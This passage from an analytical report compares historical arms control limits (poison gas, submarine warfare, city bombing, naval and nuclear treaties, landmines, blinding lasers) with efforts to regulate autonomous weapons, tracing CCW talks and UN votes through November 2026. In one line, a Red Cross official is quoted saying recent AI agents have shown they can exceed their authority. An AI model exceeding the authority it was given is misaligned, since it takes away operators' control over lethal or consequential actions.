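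How much a partial treaty could achieve therefore depends on which danger it is meant to reduce. It could limit sales to small states and make some regional wars less destructive if enough buyers joined and stayed in. It would do very little to prevent an accidental war between major powers, because their patrols would still meet in disputed waters, following rules that neither power had shown the other.

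## Which limits on earlier weapons lasted, and why?

Britain and Germany had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it on the other's soldiers or cities. Both had also promised in September 1939 to spare civilians, and they held back for most of a year before bombing each other's cities. Hatred or desperation alone can't explain why limits fail, because the same two enemies kept one limit and broke the other.

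Scharre and Lamberth explain such cases by asking whether states want a limit and whether they can keep it. How much they want it depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against its perceived horror or danger: cruel wounds, harm to civilians, or a tendency to start arms races and wars. Whether they can keep it depends on four conditions:

- The limit draws a clear line, such as "no gas".
- Armed forces can obey it in a real war.
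- Each side can see whether the other is obeying.
- Only a few states have to take part.

Whether a limit on a weapon lasts depends mostly on the weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but their owners keep them because nothing else is as powerful. Other factors matter too, since most armies have given up gas even though it would still be useful in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim.

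Scharre and Lamberth build on two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who agree that effective weapons are the hardest to restrict. Watts, who looks at regulation of every kind, argues that powerful states often try to suppress disruptive weapons that threaten their position, but rarely succeed. He also thinks a weapon is harder to restrict if army doctors can already treat the wounds it causes. Crootof, who looks only at bans, considers whether a weapon is the only means of doing something, how narrowly the ban is worded, and which states support it. Both sets of factors suggest that autonomous weapons may be hard to restrict. A drone that picks its own target inflicts the same wounds as one with a pilot, and in some places, such as deep water where radio doesn't reach, only an autonomous weapon may work.

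### Poison gas in two wars

In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas into the French and British lines. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles, although it had already fired gas shells twice, without effect. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and by the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

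The Geneva Protocol of 1925 renewed the ban on using gas in war, but many states ratified it on the condition that they could use gas against an enemy that used it first. In the Second World War, the major powers each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used it in battle. Japan used small amounts against China, which had no gas of its own.

A treaty banned gas in both world wars, so the law can't explain why armies used it in only one of them. Scharre and Lamberth think the main change was what commanders knew. In 1915 they were desperate to break a stalemate, and gas might have won the war. By 1939 they expected it to bring retaliation and little else. If Germany invaded, Britain planned to use explosives against troops on the beaches, where they would work better than gas, and to save gas for captured ports, where dockworkers had no masks.

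The rule's simplicity also helped. Schelling pointed out that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Governments could also keep gas in central stores, out of reach of junior officers who might break the limit by mistake.

### Submarines and the bombing of cities

The law of war at sea required a warship to warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. This suited large surface ships. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

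German submarines mostly obeyed the rule in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. Germany showed restraint on and off until January 1917, when it announced it would sink ships without warning. The United States entered the war in April.

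Governments then put the same rule into treaties in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his navy to follow it, but compliance broke down within weeks, partly because merchant ships were radioing the positions of submarines to British warships. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule failed because submarines could comply only by giving up the stealth that made them useful. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a simpler rule, such as attacking only warships, could have worked better, though navies would have had to give up much more.

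The limit on bombing failed instead because Germany's first target, Poland, could do little in return. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, claiming that the law protected only undefended cities. Poland managed a single air raid on Germany. Hitler was much more careful with Britain, which had a strong bomber force. He told his forces not to provoke an air war, and later reserved for himself any decision to bomb civilians in reprisal.

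After Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, Britain began attacking oil plants, railways and factories in German cities. Its bombers were so inaccurate that in practice they hit the cities at random. On the night of 24 August, several German crews lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

There was no sharp line between bombing a factory and bombing the houses around it, and neither air force could reliably avoid hitting the houses. Fear of reprisal kept the limit in place for months, until an accident looked like a deliberate attack and reprisals by both sides ended it.

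### Counting ships and warheads

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 to avoid a ruinous race in battleships. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of large warships, and France and Italy 1.75 tons each, for every five tons it allowed Britain and the United States each. It left out cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Talks on these failed in 1927, but the London treaty of 1930 limited them too. Japan resented its smaller share, walked out of the next conference and let the limits expire in 1936.

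The naval treaties were possible because only five states had to agree, none of them could hide a battleship, and all five wanted to save money. The treaties ended because Japan no longer wanted them. Better inspection would not have helped, since Japan announced its departure.

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their nuclear forces in 1972, with a freeze on missile launchers and a treaty restricting missile defences. A 1987 treaty banned a whole class of intermediate-range missiles, and a 1991 treaty reduced the long-range arsenals. New START, in force from 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. The rules were complicated, but only two states had to agree on them, and each could watch the other's silos and submarines by satellite. Like the naval treaties, they also restricted what states could own in peacetime, so soldiers never had to obey them in battle.

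Other countries helped to bring these agreements down. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 because it feared missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that the intermediate-range treaty did not bind China, then tested missiles that the treaty prohibited, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The war in Ukraine did more to weaken New START. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor ready. Two-party limits are easier to agree on than wider ones, but they last only as long as both parties can safely ignore other countries.

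### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had fielded such a weapon, though many could have built one, and none has fielded one since. The reasoning behind the ban is odd, because the law allows soldiers to kill the same people. But armies gave up very little, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which serve much the same purpose on the battlefield. The drafters also avoided having to predict the technology, because they banned weapons by their intended effect. If they had limited a laser's power instead, engineers might later have found a way around the limit.

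Landmines have been subject to two kinds of rule, limits on their use and a complete ban. The CCW's protocol allowed mines near towns if they were close to a military target, or if signs or fences warned civilians. Many armies ignored these conditions, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. When states took up the subject under the CCW in 1995, only 14 supported a ban. Campaigners and sympathetic governments then went outside the CCW, and 122 states signed a treaty in 1997 that banned antipersonnel mines completely. States have since destroyed over 53 million mines or removed them from their arsenals. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

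The ban did better than the protocol, but the comparison somewhat overstates the ban's effect, because the states that joined were those most willing to give up mines. It has since lost members that feel threatened by Russia, which used at least seven types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which the treaty does not allow to leave during a war, said it was suspending its obligations.

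These governments withdrew because mines had become more valuable to them militarily. They feared invasion, mines were a cheap way to slow an army down, and their main enemy had never accepted the ban. The mines were no less cruel than before, and the rule was still clear. More than 160 other states have stayed in the treaty.

### Reprisal and the law

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that legal status has had little effect on whether states keep an agreement, and that fear of retaliation in kind has had much more. In the Second World War, restraint followed the victim's ability to retaliate more closely than it followed the law. Japan used gas on China but not on the United States. Germany bombed Warsaw at once but waited almost a year before setting out to destroy London. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad gassed his own people, who could not retaliate in kind, both before and after his government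 joined the treaty against chemical weapons.

States have also kept limits that no law required. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested anti-satellite weapons, then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s without a treaty. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing any prisoner who carried one.

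Law probably matters in less direct ways. A treaty lets enemies agree on what is banned before a war starts, when they can still discuss it calmly. It can also remove weapons before anyone is tempted to use them, as the chemical weapons treaty of 1993 did by requiring members to destroy their stocks. In July 2023 inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Fear of reprisal also can't explain every case of restraint. No nuclear power has used nuclear weapons on a country without them since 1945, although such a country could not retaliate in kind. Lamberth and Scharre treat this as a rare case in which a moral norm has restrained states, and think the norm may be weakening.

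An agreement can survive a violation. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes how the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty, and the two governments signed the intermediate-range missile treaty in 1987, two years before they settled the dispute. The United States had time to argue about the radar because it did not threaten to give the Soviet Union a quick, decisive military advantage.

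### Did the treaties change what states did?

States may all obey a treaty simply because it requires very little of them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this objection in 1996 to research that found high rates of compliance with international agreements. States choose which treaties to sign, and they prefer those that require only what they meant to do anyway. High compliance results from that choice, so it is weak evidence about whether a more demanding treaty would hold.

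Suppose two states each plan to build 450 armed drones. If they agree on a limit of 500, both will comply without changing their plans. If they agree on 100, each gives up 350 drones and could gain a large advantage by secretly building them. The lower limit achieves much more, but it also needs closer monitoring and a stronger threat of retaliation.

The ban on blinding lasers fits the objection best, since no army had to give up anything it owned. The landmine treaty fits it in part. Some members may have thought they were giving up a weapon they no longer needed, and several changed their minds when they needed it. Other limits required large sacrifices. To comply with the Washington treaty, navies scrapped battleships and abandoned others half-built. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 treaty. But these two agreements lasted 14 and 32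 years, while the laser ban, which required almost nothing of its members, is still in force.

The ban on expanding bullets, agreed in 1899, is a partial exception. These bullets flatten inside the body, so they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, which is why many police forces use them. Armies have largely done without them for more than a century. This suggests that states can keep a limit for a very long time even if it puts them at some military disadvantage, provided the disadvantage would not decide a war.

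The objection also applies to Scharre and Lamberth's account. They worked out their factors from cases whose results they already knew, and it is easy to decide afterwards that a weapon that states gave up had little value. Their factors are therefore more useful for comparing weapons than for predicting whether a particular treaty will hold.

### When rivals agree

Why limits last is a separate question from when enemies sign them. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval inside one state makes its rival less sure what to expect, which is surprising because uncertainty is usually seen as a cause of war.

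Vaynman starts from what a state already believes about its rival. A state that is nearly certain its rival would cheat won't sign anything. A new leader or a domestic crisis may then make it think that cooperation has a real chance, in which case it takes the risk, but only with intrusive inspections. Vaynman calls this "risking". If the state had trusted its rival, and the two had been holding back informally, the same upheaval makes it want a written agreement with modest reporting requirements. She calls this "hedging".

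To illustrate the first of these with invented numbers, suppose a state that holds back gains 3 points if its rival does too and loses 7 if the rival cheats. With inspections, which are expensive but catch cheating early, the state gains 2 points if the rival holds back and loses 1 if it cheats.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Restraint without inspections | Restraint with inspections | Best choice |
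|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −6 | −0.7 | No agreement (0) |
| 50% | −2 | 0.5 | Treaty with inspections |
| 10% | 2 | 1.7 | Informal restraint |

A treaty with inspections becomes worth signing when the chance that the rival will cheat falls from 90% to 50%.

Vaynman's opening example is the 1987 treaty. American officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Soviet advisers studied Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Neither side trusted the other, and they agreed on detailed inspections. If she is right, hostility between Washington, Beijing and Moscow doesn't rule out a deal, and a change of leadership in any of them might lead to one. But political upheavals are much more common than treaties, so most must end without one. The doubts that help rivals sign may also return, and be worse, under the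 next leader.

### How autonomous weapons compare

Scharre and Lamberth's factors give autonomous weapons a rather poor score:

| Factor | Autonomous weapons | A similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High where the enemy jams radios or attacks very fast, lower elsewhere | Aircraft and submarines |
| Horror or danger | Ordinary wounds, but a risk of mistaken attacks and unintended war that no famous disaster has yet shown | Gas before 1915 |
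| Clear line | Poor, because many ships already carry automatic guns and states dispute how much human control is enough | The bombing of cities |
| Ability to comply | Good for a weapon whose owner can predict it, poor for one that may attack the wrong thing | The bombers that hit London by mistake |
| Visible compliance | Poor for software, better for large ships and aircraft | Biological weapons for software, battleships for ships |
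| Few necessary parties | No for small drones, yes for large ships and aircraft | Landmines for drones, the naval treaties for ships |

Autonomous weapons therefore look more like aircraft in the 1930s than like blinding lasers. Unpredictability does the most damage to a government's ability to comply. A government can't promise that its weapons will stay away from cities or neutral ships if it doesn't know what they will attack. Its rival may then mistake an accidental attack for a deliberate one, as Britain did in August 1940.

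Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about AI as a whole. This preliminary working paper compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI worse placed on every one:

- It has extreme strategic value.
- Its civilian and military uses are inseparable.
- Nobody can verify limits on it.
- Developing it brings prestige, not shame.
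- It is cheap to enter the field.
- It has no substitutes.
- Governments have only years to act, where they once had decades.
- Economic and military motives push in the same direction.

The comparison concerns AI that approaches or exceeds human intelligence, which is far more capable than a munition that searches for radars. It also leaves out lasers, landmines and warships. Some of its ratings make the older weapons look easier to limit than they were. It lists biological weapons as observable, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme into the 1990s after signing the treaty that banned them. It also rates nuclear weapons as having conventional substitutes, which is hard to reconcile with how reluctant nuclear states are to give them up.

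For autonomous weapons, the claim holds best for verification and, at least with small drones, for the low cost of entry. It does not hold for reputation. A company may gain prestige from a powerful AI model, but campaigners have attached some stigma to "killer robots", and many governments want to ban at least some of them.

The other five dimensions give mixed results. Autonomous weapons are more useful than gas but less powerful than nuclear weapons. A remotely piloted drone can often do the job of an autonomous one, unless the enemy jams its link. Governments have had more than a decade to discuss these weapons, though armed forces were already using some of them when the talks began. Drone makers and civilian companies need much of the same software for navigation and recognising objects, but civilian companies don't need machines that select people to kill. Lamberth and Scharre add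 that earlier governments restricted gas and submarines without trying to control chemistry or engines. Those limits often failed, but not because submarines were hard to tell from civilian ships.

Dasdan also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides' drone use rose from dozens a month to thousands within two years. Dasdan argues that if governments could not control piloted drones, they will do even worse with autonomous ones. But no treaty had limited piloted drones before the war, so there was no agreement to break. The war is better evidence about military value. Generals in 1939 had little reason to use gas again because they had seen it fail to win a war, whereas today's generals have watched cheap drones destroy tanks and ships for more than four years.

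## What have states agreed on military AI so far?

States have not agreed on any binding limit specific to autonomous weapons. They have agreed on a description of such weapons, a non-binding list of possible rules, and several political declarations. On 21 November 2026, they told a group of experts to write an "instrument" but left its legal force open. The general laws of war apply in the meantime, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms.

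### The CCW talks, 2013–2026

The members of the CCW took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the members then set up a formal expert group, the GGE. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2021 it could not agree on a report, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* (2021). Disputes over procedure also hindered the talks. In November 2025 the annual meeting of the CCW's members skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

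The experts' instructions have nevertheless become more ambitious:

| Year | What the CCW's members told the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions" that the technology raises, at an informal meeting |
| 2016 | Continue as a formal group |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument", without settling its legal nature |
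| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and recommend its legal nature |

Under the latest mandate, the experts are now supposed to produce a complete text, where before they produced measures or elements. Much of the argument in November 2026 was about the word "elaborate", but that word had been in the experts' mandate since 2021, as the GGE on LAWS (2022) records.

The 2023 mandate was the first to run for three years, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Under the mandate, the group was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible and report to the Review Conference at the end of 2026. At the opening of the last session, the chair told delegates their task was to agree on the elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026).

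They adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that 128 countries had agreed to it (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). That is the total number of states in the CCW, and a state can choose not to block a text without supporting every line of it.

States reached consensus only after the American and Russian delegations had the requirements for predictable and reliable weapons removed, which weakened the text. RBC-Ukraine reports that they spent about 15 hours on amendments. Still, no military power in the CCW blocked the text, which treats human control as necessary. But these powers have not agreed on what human control consists of or promised to exercise it.

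### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. Its resolutions on this subject are not binding, but they show where governments stand. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

| Year and stage | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
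|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Collect states' views in a report |
| 2024, Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Hold consultations under the UN |
| 2025, Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026, committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiate an instrument |

The figures come from a United Nations press release for 2023, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), the UN General Assembly's voting record for 2025, and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* for 29 October 2026. Committee and Assembly totals aren't strictly comparable. In 2025, for example, the committee approved the draft by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The same text gained eight more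 votes in the Assembly a few weeks later.

Support has hardly changed in four years, although the resolutions now call for much more. Five states voted against in both 2023 and 2026, but only Belarus and Russia did so both times. The other three in 2023 were India, Mali and Niger. In 2026 they were Israel, North Korea and the United States, which had voted in favour in 2023, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. India voted for the 2025 resolution and acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns" (India, 2025).

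The Red Cross describes the 2026 resolution as a call by 163 states "to negotiate an instrument", a phrase that also covers a political commitment, so a vote for the resolution is not a vote for a binding treaty. This probably explains why reports differ on how many states wanted binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) puts the number at nearly 100, Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) at around 100, and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("Killer robots are already here"), which retells a Guardian report, at more than 100. The conference never voted on the question. Stop Killer Robots' running count of 98 is the closest thing to a primary source, but the group campaigns for a treaty.

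Fewer states wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* counts at least 50, including France and Germany. Antena 3 instead lists France and Germany, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, as preferring a non-binding agreement. Both accounts could be partly right, because a government can want negotiations to start soon and still prefer that they produce a non-binding agreement.

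### Five days in Geneva

States had two proposals before them when the Review Conference opened on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to launch negotiations on binding rules and finish them within a year. The United States had proposed in early October to spend five years on a non-binding text. Campaigners thought a year was realistic because, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued just before the conference, the experts had already identified the elements of a treaty. Bonnie Docherty, an adviser at Human Rights Watch, said states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

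Delegates could not begin with either proposal, because Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to The Insider, a Russian outlet, Russia wanted to restrict the participation of the European Union and non-governmental organisations, and accused the EU of politicising the talks. Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia was using procedure to stop the EU from using the event to denounce the war in Ukraine. Several formal meetings were cancelled because of the dispute, and much of the bargaining moved to closed meetings.

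States that have not joined the CCW were excluded from some of those negotiations. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest, Antena 3 reports. In January, the experts' chair had made more effort to include such states, holding a separate online consultation for them (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

Delegates in Geneva reached a compromise under which experts will spend two years elaborating an instrument instead of negotiating one. Løvold, who followed the talks, writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The president of the talks, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said only that "some delegations" had objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak. Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they should regulate.

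The mandate also lets the experts recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol, Anews reports, so Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, could say that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". But a single state can block such an instrument by refusing a passage in the text, refusing the recommendation on legal form, or accepting both and then objecting when the CCW's members meet to adopt the result. The seven states' proposal would have removed some of this uncertainty by setting the aim at the start.

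Because of the procedural quarrels, the conference also failed to do one of its ordinary jobs, which is to review how well states are carrying out the CCW's existing rules. Nakamitsu called this "very unfortunate" at a time of growing wars.

### Summits and declarations

Governments have also made political commitments outside the CCW, none of them legally binding. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. Russia was not invited. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China declined. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and China and the United States did not sign.

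None of the three texts banned a weapon. They became more specific as the number of signatories fell. The one in Spain covered things most militaries would say they already do, such as setting clear chains of command, assessing risks, testing and training.

At the first summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it commit to senior review, testing and the ability to switch a system off, measures much like those in the Pentagon's directive. The first version also said that states should keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that sentence when it revised the text in November 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China, Russia and India had not.

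The declaration formally still stands because endorsements don't expire. But it has no inspectors or penalties, and it has relied on American leadership from the start. In February 2026 the United States refused to sign a broadly similar text in Spain, and in November its offer to the CCW was five years of new work on guidelines. Other signatories can reasonably question how committed the United States still is to the declaration it wrote.

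### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had jointly said so. The statement is one sentence long and does not define control or provide a way to verify compliance. It also does not cover software that warns leaders of an attack or recommends a response, though such software may influence a decision that a human formally makes.

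Nuclear powers have been wary of going further in a UN text. In late 2025 the First Committee voted 118 to 9 for a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons, according to a United Nations press release. Russia, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. France had promised in 2022, together with Britain and the United States, to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. France evidently accepts that principle, so it may object to the resolution's broader scope or to the idea of the General Assembly supervising nuclear forces.

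On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. According to Antena 3, American diplomats said during the week of the Geneva conference that Trump and Xi had just met at the summit of Asian and Pacific economies and discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Antena 3 also reported that Washington still hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

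An incident channel is a confidence-building measure that could help two governments understand a clash like the one at the reef, but only after the shooting. Its value will depend on whether officers use it in a real incident, when admitting a machine's mistake would be embarrassing.

### The reasons governments give

Russia, the United States and Israel all say that existing humanitarian law is enough. They argue that it already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a new treaty would only limit useful technology. The United States has argued for years in the expert group that autonomy can protect civilians, for instance through munitions that self-destruct if they miss their target, or sensors that detect people an operator would overlook. Israel has made a similar argument about precision. The argument has some force for narrow, well-tested weapons but is weaker for unpredictable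 ones, because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will attack can't know whether using it is lawful.

A second reason concerns the forum. Russia voted against the 2024 resolution as a whole and against ten of its paragraphs separately. It explained its vote in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which called the resolution's goal "unacceptable" and complained that it would undermine the existing talks in the CCW. India also considers the CCW the right place, because it wants a balance "between military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". India has said it supports the experts' work there, whereas Russia defended the CCW against the General Assembly in 2024, then spent the first days of the CCW's own conference blocking the agenda.

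China says it favours a binding instrument, but only "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls this a calculated ambiguity, according to Excélsior. In 2018 China told the experts that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It has since defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Among other features, they must be impossible to stop once started and must learn to exceed what humans expect of them. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. In October 2026 China abstained on the resolution, and in November Antena 3 listed it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

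Supporters of a treaty give two quite different arguments. One is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, which could persuade even a general with no interest in ethics. The Red Cross contrasts an autonomous weapon with a bullet, whose path is known once someone fires it, and wants a ban on weapons whose effects users can't adequately foresee or control. Laurent Gisel, who heads its arms unit, told Excélsior that recent AI agents have shown they can exceed their authority.

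The other argument is moral. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology", according to Alabama Public Radio. The Red Cross therefore also wants to ban weapons that target people directly, however reliable they are. Militaries would give up more under this second ban, because it covers weapons that work as their commanders intend. Some states might accept only the ban on unpredictable weapons, so supporters who insist on both bans may lose them.

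### Mistrust, or freedom of action?

A government may refuse limits because it doubts that its rivals would keep them. Such a state is in a prisoner's dilemma, and would sign a treaty that was certain to bind its rivals. Another government may refuse even that treaty because it expects to win the race or sees little danger in the weapons, and would rather be free to build what it likes. Outsiders can't tell which motive a state has just from its refusal to sign.

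The reasons governments give suggest that they are more concerned with keeping their freedom of action than with cheating. A state that mainly feared cheating would presumably ask for inspections, or say that it would accept limits if a named rival did. Russia and the United States instead say that existing law is sufficient. Although they are rivals, their diplomats removed the same words from the September text, and distrust of the other side doesn't make a requirement for predictable weapons less useful. Both may fear cheating but prefer not to say so, because they would then be asked which inspections they would allow on their own drones.

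The refusals in Spain are also hard to explain by mistrust. The principles were voluntary, so a signatory could have ignored them if its rival did, and would have lost almost nothing by being cheated. The United States had endorsed similar texts in 2023 and 2024, when it had much the same reasons to distrust China. The larger change was in Washington. WGCU reports that doubts about international law have grown under Trump, and that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned on the eve of the conference against "quoting laws to men with swords".

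However, the United States has not acted as if it simply prefers no agreement. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegation in Geneva looked for a statement everyone could accept, while Russia's acted in bad faith. The United States also offered to work on guidelines, though five years is a long time to spend on a voluntary text. It may want common standards that it can influence and leave when it chooses. A state that refuses to sign a treaty may still limit its own use of a weapon. WGCU points out that the United States never joined the landmine treaty but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stocks.

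Russia blocked the agenda partly to keep the EU from talking about Ukraine, a motive that had little to do with autonomous weapons and could have held up a meeting on almost any subject. But that can't explain why Russia still refused the word "negotiate" on the last night, after the conference had found a way to meet. Russia is using drones in a war it does not want to lose, so it seems more likely that it refused because it wants to keep its freedom of action, at least while the war lasts.

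China's position is much harder to interpret. "When conditions have matured" could mean that China would accept limits if the United States did, as one would expect in an assurance game, or that it would never accept them. China has not had to choose, because other states have blocked every binding proposal before it came to a decision. Like Ukraine, China can appear open to a treaty without giving up much while Russia is likely to object. It is also unclear whether some of the states behind the 163 votes in New York would accept binding limits.

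Mistrust is easier to see among the states in between. The Dutch minister who spoke in Spain of a prisoner's dilemma wanted limits but worried about being bound alone. India changed its vote after sponsors altered the text, which suggests that it objected to particular terms and not to any rule at all. The 2024 nuclear statement by the United States and China showed that rivals can agree without inspections when neither wants what it is giving up. No sensible leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. If the two governments felt the same way about unpredictable drones, a similar statement should have been easy to write, unless the difficulty was deciding which drones to cover.

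Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

- **A treaty that binds a state only when its rivals join.** Negotiators could provide that the limits take effect after the United States, Russia and China have all ratified them. This removes the risk of being bound alone, though not the risk of secret cheating. A state that still refused to discuss it would probably be protecting its freedom of action. The 1996 nuclear test ban has a clause of this kind, requiring 44 named states to ratify, and it has never come into force, so the clause is better as a test of intentions than as a way to get a treaty quickly.
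- **What states try to delete.** If a delegation accepts a limit and argues about how to check it, mistrust is the likelier obstacle. If it removes the limit while the text is still voluntary, the limit itself is what it dislikes. The September deletions are the best evidence of this kind so far.
- **How a state reacts to a rival's restraint.** Suppose the United States announced that its uncrewed boats would not fire without human approval in the South China Sea, and let China watch them there. A China held back by mistrust would have a reason to answer with a similar step. One that valued its freedom of action would enjoy the safer waters and change nothing.
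- **What officials say in private.** Internal papers would show whether planners worked out what mutual restraint would be worth to them or, like the British army in 1903, never listed it as an option. Such records usually take decades to appear.

The experts' two years of work on the instrument should provide some of the second kind of evidence, if delegations record who asked for which changes. Closed meetings make that harder, and after the week in November, several governments may prefer to keep them closed.

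## Which limits on military AI could hold?

A limit on weapons is most likely to last if a state gains little by breaking it alone, if other states would notice, and if only a few states have to join. Meeting one condition well can make up for meeting another poorly. In the earlier example, it took a 40% chance of detection to deter a state that could gain 4 points by cheating. If the state could gain only 1 point, about 14% would be enough, and if it could gain nothing, no monitoring would be needed.

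Governments and campaigners have proposed many limits. The six below range from a rule that the United States and China already endorse to a treaty that the main producers would probably refuse.

### Human control over nuclear launch

One possible rule would require a person to make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would prohibit a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in 2024. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had proposed such an agreement in a 2021 report for CNAS, along with a ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers and submarines.

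Most nuclear states would gain little by breaking a rule that keeps humans in control of nuclear launches, because they don't want a machine to make that decision. Horowitz and Scharre expect states to sign only if the rule matches what they already do. If one state broke the rule, the others would also have little reason to do the same. The United States, for example, would presumably keep people in charge of its own missiles even if Russia didn't.

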